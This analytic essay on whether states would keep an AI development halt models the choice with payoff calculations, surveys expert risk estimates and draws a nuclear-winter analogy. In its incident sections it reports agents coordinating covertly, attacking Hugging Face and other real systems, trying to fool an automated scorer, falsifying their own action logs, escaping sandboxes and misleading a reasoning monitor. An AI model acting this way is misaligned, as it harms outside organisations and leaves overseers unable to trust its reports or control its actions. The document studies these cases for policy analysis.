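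Tan doubts that an owner can separate small losses from vast ones, because both come from the same underlying misalignment and the owner can't attach reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes when it deploys the system (Knightian uncertainty). On this view, the owner has no sound basis for dismissing the worst outcomes. This is a good reason not to treat a cyber system as harmless. But an owner without exact probabilities can still think that a system that breaks into computers is less likely to end civilisation than one that can run a whole research programme. Small differences in that judgement can decide whether the state is deterred. If the loss is 99, a 2% risk deters it but a 0.5% risk doesn't.

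### When one system leads to the next

The offset can return if breaking the halt at the trigger leads to stronger systems. Suppose the system at the trigger is worth 0.3 and again brings a 50% chance of losing 0.2, so building it is worth 0.2. A much stronger system would be worth 1, with a 10% chance of losing 19, so building it is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.

If a state is sure it would stop after the first system, it breaks the halt and gains 0.2. If it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it would go on to the second, it keeps the halt, because the expected loss from the second then outweighs the gain from the first.

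Breaking the halt gives a state's rival a reason to build too, which puts both of them in Tan's suicide region, so the state might take a second step it expects to regret. It could instead stop while its rival builds the stronger system. If defeat counts as a loss of 1, that outcome is worth −0.9 − 1.9 = −2.8, and a 7% chance of it is enough to cancel the gain from the first system.

A far-sighted government should see a larger offset when the halt was triggered by automated AI research than when it was triggered by cyber capability. A state could use a powerful hacking tool for years without building anything stronger, but the main use of a system that automates AI research is to build its successor. A state that breaks a halt to get such a system therefore has less reason to believe it would stop there.

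However, the state might expect a warning before the second step. If the first system misbehaved, engineers could study it and refuse to build a successor until they had fixed the problem. Suppose tests would catch three out of four systems that were going to escape control, and the state would abandon any project that failed them. The chance of an undetected failure would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and the second step would be worth 0.9 − 0.475, or about 0.43. In this example, the second step is worth taking if tests catch just over half of the dangerous systems.

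A government's confidence that it can control an AI system rests largely on believing that trouble will show up early and that someone will act on it. The events of 2026 gave some evidence about both beliefs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to exploit flaws in software inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and retrieve secret text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks were hard or impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

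The agents were also supposed to work alone. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software store as a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications.

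OpenAI said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the incident, but it had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts. METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it provided about $400,000 in free access to its models. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from the removals it pointed out.

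The events before the attack are the most worrying part for anyone relying on early warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic crashed the software store on 4 July. Engineers closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

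OpenAI had several warnings and didn't understand them. The people responding to the July crash didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. A secret state project might do worse, because secrecy tends to keep teams from sharing information. It might also do better if a security service ran it and treated every unexplained connection as an attack.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

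After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cyber evaluations. It later found a fourth, from January. In each case an outside partner had built the test, and the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped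 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After closer study, it decided that they also involved biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In this case, an owner raised its estimate of the danger only after the incidents, using evidence already in its logs.

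Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July, though the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

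All of these incidents were limited, though the one at OpenAI comes closer to the loss of control feared in models of AI races. Anthropic found no sign that Claude coordinated with other agents, hid its actions or pursued anything beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some worked on projects that no longer helped with their own tasks. OpenAI was still able to stop the runs and lock away the model that had driven most of the attack.

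### Why an owner might still feel in control

Both companies can explain much of what went wrong, and the explanation is partly reassuring. OpenAI had left its strongest protections out of the evaluations. When it later tested the model with the instructions and software its customers use, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

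Newer models also behaved better in the companies' tests. OpenAI used the hardest hacking tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

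These results count against the idea that a stronger system must be harder to control. But each company was testing its own models on a danger it had just discovered, and a model that avoids that danger may still fail in a different way. Anthropic still calls the newer models' rates concerning, and says it isn't sure how well its simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

Monitoring also had a mixed record in Anthropic's tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the model's claims about a simulation that nobody was at risk. An owner that uses one AI to monitor another needs some assurance that the two won't make the same mistake.

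Owners also have reason for confidence because engineers can trace some bad behaviour to its causes in training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model was learning to game its rewards, and it discarded three days of training to remove the habit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a model trained on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on, or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's production models misbehaved less in the same cyber simulations.

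The experiment suggests that removing flawed tasks makes a model safer. It also supports Tan's view that small and large failures can share a cause, because rewarding petty cheating made the model willing to do serious harm. Removing flawed tasks depends on finding them. Anthropic checked its training tasks in the spring and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

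An optimistic owner could conclude from this record that control problems are ordinary engineering problems: engineers find them, trace them to a missing safeguard or a bad training task, and do better with the next model. That may be right for systems at the level of a cyber trigger. But the method depends on surviving the first failure. Both companies built their best tests after learning from an incident what to look for, and a system for which D is 99 might not leave anyone a chance to do that. A long run of contained incidents is also little help in judging whether the risk from such a system is 2% or 0.5%.

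### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after the incidents, so their pauses are a rough test of whether owners respond to danger from their own systems. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The table is based on the companies' own accounts.

| Company | What stopped | How long, and what followed |
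|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Some resumed quickly under new controls, others only after further changes |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, followed by smaller-scale work |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August, with some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September |
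| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August with new rules for the evaluators |
| Anthropic | RL on its higher-risk tasks | Several weeks, with most RL running again by 31 August |

Neither company stopped altogether. OpenAI continued other research and its customer products, and later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research". Anthropic told Axios that its pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

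OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Tan expects warning shots to do little to slow the race. Tan's examples are a trading program that sets off a global financial collapse and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Two leading companies paused after the far milder Hugging Face incident, so on a simple reading the pauses count against Tan's prediction.

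But Tan's prediction is about the race as a whole, and the race continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run within six weeks of detecting the attack, and released a model at its highest danger level soon afterwards. The pauses also fit Tan's theory quite well if the incidents changed something other than D. Each company learned that its own systems were riskier than it had thought, which raises q. Each also faced costs that its rivals would not share, such as damage to its reputation, and these private costs don't cancel out.

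A pause also requires giving up much less than a halt does. Suppose winning is worth 1, defeat −1 and losing control −9, and two evenly matched companies carry similar risks. If a two-week pause lowers a company's chance of winning by two percentage points, the company loses at most 0.04, because winning is worth at most 2 more than losing. Cutting its own risk of losing control by one percentage point is worth 0.1 if it wins, or 0.05 given an even chance of winning. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the new safeguards reduce that risk by about 0.8 points. With the same figures, a state would keep a halt only if it put the total risk of losing control above 10%, even with a rival it trusted completely.

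### From companies to states

The pauses are weak evidence about what states would do under a halt, because the companies chose when to stop and restart, and lost only a few weeks. A state that keeps to a halt gives up what it hoped to gain from the system for as long as the halt lasts, and others help decide when it ends.

Companies also have less to fear than states from coming second, and they work more publicly than military programmes do. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A state whose agents broke into a foreign network might deny responsibility, or see the break-in as a sign that the agents could be useful.

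Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that others can verify. It wants field-wide pacing "as soon as possible", but it hasn't promised to stop alone. In February 2026 it rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

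Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign. To her, pacing means laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, adds that nothing guarantees they will take enough time under market pressure. In a race between states, the pressure would come from the rival's military. Each government might also believe that its own engineers were the safer ones, the belief behind Tan's saviour premium.

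A state might be more cautious than a company because it has no quarterly revenue to protect. AISI's quick response also shows that a government body can treat misbehaving agents as a security emergency. But AISI was testing other people's models and lost nothing by stopping. A ministry that had staked its country's position on a secret project would find it harder to stop.

The pauses suggest that owners stop when they doubt their control and resume once they believe they have regained it, which can happen before they understand what went wrong. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning while it was still investigating why its models had acted as they did. Its later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Anthropic had better monitoring when it restarted, and it may well have been right to go ahead. A state that feared its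 rival was close behind could make the same decision on much weaker evidence.

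## How far laboratories and governments differ in their estimates

A government deciding whether to break a halt relies on its officials' estimate of q, the probability that building the next system ends in loss of control. But companies hold most of the evidence. They watch how a model behaves in training, can test it for months before release, and keep the logs when something goes wrong. Officials learn much of this only if a company tells them.

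### What people in the laboratories estimate

Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, at around 20%. Altman and Hassabis have avoided giving a number, though both accept that the risk isn't zero, and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), where doom can mean anything from human extinction to humanity losing control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave CNN a range of 10% to 20% in August 2026, but said that any such number is a wild guess.

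Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. This is his personal view, and he considers the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

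Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and later became chief scientist at Britain's AISI, puts it at about one half. Both spoke in video interviews published in 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number work on safety.

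Surveys reach a wider group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median among the 1,321 people who answered it was 5%. Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median was around 50%.

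AI Impacts, which runs this series of surveys, asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If many people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion could explain much of the change in the median. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and 26% saw at least a 25% chance.

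Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) puts the response rate to the AI Impacts survey at only 10%. It adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its respondents. The survey is therefore better evidence of views across the research field than of views inside the laboratories. Wording can also change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced medians more than 69 years apart.

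Two surveys of experts asked about other outcomes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents results from the Forecasting Research Institute's long-term panel of AI experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a survey of 272 specialists by a group at MIT.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
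| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |

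These figures cover everything that anyone might do with AI, sometimes over many decades, and some include deliberate misuse, so none of them is q. A state deciding whether to break a halt needs to know how much danger it would add by building one particular system while its rival holds back.

The forecasting panel comes closest to estimating q. The difference between its two medians suggests that rapid progress, which a halt is meant to prevent, adds about eight percentage points of risk. If q were 8%, the danger would deter a state that trusted its rival if D, the loss from losing control, were more than 11.5 times V, the value of winning. But the panel counted only deaths, so it left out a permanent loss of control that killed few people, and it included catastrophes in which people used AI as a weapon.

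### What governments have said and done

The American, British and Chinese governments don't appear to have published any estimate of the probability of losing control of AI. Their statements and actions are the best available substitute, but neither can be turned into a number.

The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 dealt with AI mostly as something rivals would use. The agencies expected China to try to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That helps in estimating K, the loss if a rival wins, and the chance that the rival builds, but it has little bearing on q. The assessment also predates the incidents of 2026, and the agencies may give the president a different account in private.

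In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute does study loss of control, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, lists it as a risk to prevent. But a government could list this risk whether it thought the probability was 1% or 30%, so the listing doesn't show its estimate.

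Independent scientists wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments support. According to Scribner, the scientists concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. An official could reasonably take that as reassurance. Hubinger also thinks today's models are fairly safe, and his 10% estimate is about much stronger ones. Part of the apparent gap between laboratories and governments may exist because they are thinking about different systems.

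The US government has intervened when it judged a capability dangerous. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. But barring foreigners from a model mainly guards against what they might do with it. If the government had feared losing control of the model, it would have restricted Americans' access too.

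Other measures would have given the government more information about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. All of this is consistent with a low official estimate of the risk, but also with a higher one that officials keep to themselves or discount.

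### When two governments disagree

If a rival is certain to keep the halt, a 15% risk deters a state when D is more than about 5.7 times V. A 2% risk deters it only when D is more than 49 times V. When D is between those two thresholds, a government that estimates the risk at 15% keeps the halt and one that estimates it at 2% breaks it, even if they agree on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose two states both value a safe win at 1, a safe defeat at −1 and loss of control at −20. State A thinks any such system has a 15% chance of escaping control, and state B thinks the chance is 2%. If both build, they are equally likely to win. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and each state's payoff is calculated from its own estimate.

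| | B keeps the halt | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the halt | 0, 0 | −3.85, 0.58 |
| A builds | −2.15, −1.38 | −3.00, −0.40 |

B thinks a race has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, so it does better by building, whatever A does. A thinks the chance is 15% and would keep the halt with a partner it trusted. But if A knows B's estimate, it expects B to build. A then loses 3.00 if it also builds and 3.85 if it holds back, so it joins the race.

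B also ends up worse off than under the halt, at −0.40 instead of 0, so it might keep the halt if it expected A to respond. It does so if it thinks A is more than about 59% likely to notice at once and catch up enough to have an even chance of winning. Fast inspections can therefore make up for a low estimate of the danger, though B would have to believe that a head start would give it very little advantage.

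In practice, A has to guess what B believes. With these payoffs, A keeps the halt as long as it thinks B is less than about 72% likely to build. A can't rely on B's public statements, because a government that planned to cheat would want its rival to think it feared losing control.

The two governments don't need to agree, however. If B trusts A completely, it has reason to keep the halt once its own estimate of the risk rises above 4.8%, less than a third of A's. It is probably easier to persuade an optimistic government that the risk is 5% or 6% than that it is 15%.

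### Why the estimates may differ

Laboratories know about systems that officials may not have seen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Such a system is also a likely trigger for a halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities can undermine restraint between rivals. Hidden capabilities can also leave a company's own government with an estimate a generation out of date.

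Governments can also learn of incidents late. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks later. A company may need some of that time to find out what its agent did, but a government making a decision in the meantime would have lacked evidence from its own systems.

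A laboratory's report of an incident can be prompt and still mislead legislators. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from this explanation. Legislators who read only the letter would have had reason to lower their estimates of the risk just before the company raised its own.

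Officials and laboratories may also draw different conclusions from the same incident. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. An official who judges incidents by their damage will consider this one a minor problem for one company, while Amodei treats it as evidence of how such systems behave. His approach seems better if later models keep the same flaws, but nobody yet knows how many will.

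Some people suspect that laboratories' warnings serve their business interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The suspicion has some basis, since a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one, and warning that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

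But commercial interest can also lead companies to understate the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, said executives use sensible-sounding phrases with the press but express fear in private. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him saying that many people at OpenAI haven't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but are caught in a race. His account is hard to check, and he wanted to persuade the public. In a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to improve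 the industry's standards.

An official might also ask why anyone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would go on building. The laboratories usually answer that others would continue without them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among them that AI development may soon need to slow down, but that none can do it alone. Irving thinks they exaggerate this difficulty and could simply stop. If the laboratories are right, continuing to build doesn't prove that they disbelieve their own warnings. Similarly, if a government broke a halt because it feared its rival, that wouldn't prove that it disbelieved the warnings.

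Finally, experts disagree so much that an official can find support for almost any estimate. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, and the same share wanted it to develop more slowly. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can worry most about deepfakes and still see a 10% chance of disaster, but a minister who wants a reason to go ahead may overlook that.

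### Outside evaluators, incident reports and shared tests

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone. It doesn't call for a slowdown now or estimate the risk, but it does show officials that the concern extends well beyond a few people who have resigned.

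In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with permanent access to a company's systems similar to its employees' access. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though it can remove limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

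This arrangement addresses several causes of the gap, because the evaluators can see unreleased models, don't have to wait for a company to announce an incident, and don't sell AI. But six people can't read everything, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in teams and rely on decades of established practice.

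A bigger limitation for a halt is that neither Washington nor Beijing learns anything from METR about Chinese laboratories. METR can tell Washington about Anthropic's systems, and Beijing can read what METR publishes, but both sides would need evaluators whom the other side trusted. A state that was secretly breaking the halt would also keep evaluators away from the project. Embedded evaluators can therefore inform a government's estimate before it decides whether to break the halt, but they are much less useful for detecting a violation afterwards.

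Compulsory incident reporting would be simpler to set up. It could impose a deadline, so that a government didn't have to wait for a company to finish investigating. Anthropic's letter to Congress suggests that a company should also hand over the transcripts and logs, because its first interpretation may be wrong. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry some of this information if both governments were willing to reveal that much about their systems.

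Shared tests avoid part of that problem. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test models for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder reports that the proposal would let a government agency block models that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Two governments could also agree on the same tests, run them separately on their own systems and exchange only the results. Each would then know that the other had seen comparable evidence, which state A did not know in the example. But they could agree that a model attacked forbidden targets in 30% of simulations and still disagree about what that implies for q.

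### Whether better information would raise official estimates

Officials who learned more about AI would probably expect more accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 35% for the public, 62% for AI experts and 70% for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Worried people may be more likely to become AI experts, but that doesn't explain why the superforecasters gave an even higher figure. But an accident of that size is far too small to deter a state that hopes for a decisive advantage.

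The effect on estimates of catastrophe is much less certain, and detailed evidence about current models could easily lower those estimates. METR, for example, questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but still agreed that the risk was low. The most important evidence about a system that automates AI research won't exist until someone has built one, and by then the halt may already have begun.

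Suppose that tests and evaluators brought both states in the example to an estimate of 8%. B would no longer want to break a halt that A was keeping. A would fear the risk less, and would tolerate only a 42% chance of B building, down from 72%. On balance the halt would be stronger, because both states would have a reason to keep it. But if A concluded from the same evidence that B's original estimate of 2% was right, the danger would deter neither state.

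## What nuclear winter did to nuclear doctrine

In 1983 a group of American scientists warned that smoke from a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the world. If they were right, a state that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack could ruin itself even if the enemy never fired back. The argument about AI is very similar, since a dangerous AI system also endangers its owner. The closest historical test of that argument is whether the 1983 warning changed nuclear doctrine, meaning a state's settled principles for when and how it would use its weapons.

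### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off enough heat to start fires kilometres away, and its blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If a city contains enough fuel and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives smoke high into the atmosphere. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but some of the soot may reach the stratosphere, above the weather, where sunlight heats it and makes it rise further. It can stay there for years and spread around the world.

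The soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. The surface cools, less rain falls, and the ozone layer thins, which lets in more ultraviolet radiation. Harvests shrink or fail, and people starve in countries that took no part in the war.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks described the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982 but didn't calculate how much it would cool the Earth. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so in a December 1983 *Science* paper, usually called TTAPS after their initials. In its main scenario, the superpowers exploded 5,000 megatons of weapons. Land temperatures fell to −20°C after about a month and stayed below normal for 300 days. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the research that followed. Critics objected that the TTAPS model was one-dimensional, ignored climate feedbacks and dealt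 poorly with rain. Many of the better models that came later predicted less cooling, but most still found serious effects worldwide.

Recent studies have focused on a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. According to *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015), this would put about five million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere and cool the world by about 1.25°C within a year. Crop yields in China and the American Midwest would fall by 10–30%, and at least two billion people would be at risk of starvation, according to one analysis. That figure covers the effect of smaller harvests on people who are already malnourished, but not disease or further wars. A war with 4,000 American and Russian weapons would cool the world by about 8°C.

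### Sagan's proposal

Sagan, already a famous astronomer, wanted the findings to change policy. The group announced them at a conference in Washington in October 1983, two months before the peer-reviewed paper appeared, and Sagan wrote about them that month in *Parade*, a popular magazine. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he estimated the threshold for a nuclear winter at between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide. Below it, even a war that used every warhead would not cause one. He wanted the nuclear powers, which together had about 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak, to reduce their arsenals below that threshold.

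Sagan wanted a world in which nuclear winter couldn't happen, whatever leaders did and however their machines failed. He didn't trust fear of it to restrain leaders. His proposal resembles an AI halt in that both use a shared danger as a reason to agree on limits, then rely on those limits for safety.

The publicity led Congress to hold several hearings on the hypothesis, but it also made the science easier to dismiss. Sagan had opposed the arms race before he had a theory of nuclear winter, and some officials saw the theory as another way for him to argue against it.

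### A strike that harms the attacker

In January 1985, J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, worked out some of the consequences of nuclear winter for strategy. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises Gertler's argument that a severe enough first strike could harm the attacker at least as much as its victim. Malhotra and Jaworek call this the boomerang effect.

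How much the risk of nuclear winter adds to deterrence depends on how likely the victim is to retaliate. Suppose that destroying the enemy without suffering retaliation is worth 10 to the attacker and peace is worth 0. Retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by 100. A large strike also has a 20% chance of causing a nuclear winter, which lowers the payoff by another 100.

| Chance of retaliation | Payoff of striking, ignoring winter | Payoff of striking, including winter |
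|---|---|---|
| 90% | −89 | −109 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −15.5 |
| 0 | 10 | −10 |

At a 90% chance of retaliation, the attacker holds back whether or not it takes nuclear winter into account. In this example, nuclear winter changes the decision only when the chance of retaliation is below about 9%. To keep that chance high, both superpowers built forces that could survive a first strike. So even if both governments had fully accepted the nuclear winter hypothesis, it might not have affected whether either launched a surprise attack.

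Nuclear winter mattered more for weapons that the United States threatened to use first. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset what it believed were overwhelming Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Gertler (1985) argued in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* that the allies would now have another reason to doubt that America would use those weapons. Soviet leaders might invade with conventional forces, betting that Washington would be too afraid of a nuclear winter to respond with nuclear weapons. Even small battlefield weapons would no longer be a separate category if they could help cause a nuclear winter.

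Gertler advised the United States to avoid striking cities and forests, and to rely more on small nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones. But it would be dangerous for the United States to change its policy alone, so he also wanted it to persuade the Soviet Union to take the problem seriously.

Malhotra and Jaworek treat Gertler's paper as evidence of what the defence establishment's internal briefings said, which may give it too much weight. RAND describes the paper's series as less formal than its reports, and says that authors usually wrote such papers in their own time. The paper shows that at least one defence analyst understood the problem early, but not that the Pentagon accepted his analysis.

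### What the Pentagon knew and what it told Congress

Government scientists took the physics seriously. A 1983 internal study at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more. Land could cool by up to 30°C, according to a text by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents (reposted by Portside, 2024). The archive also reports that the Defense Nuclear Agency expected "atmospheric trauma" and that a 1988 study by several agencies projected severe disruption to food supplies. Ronald Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

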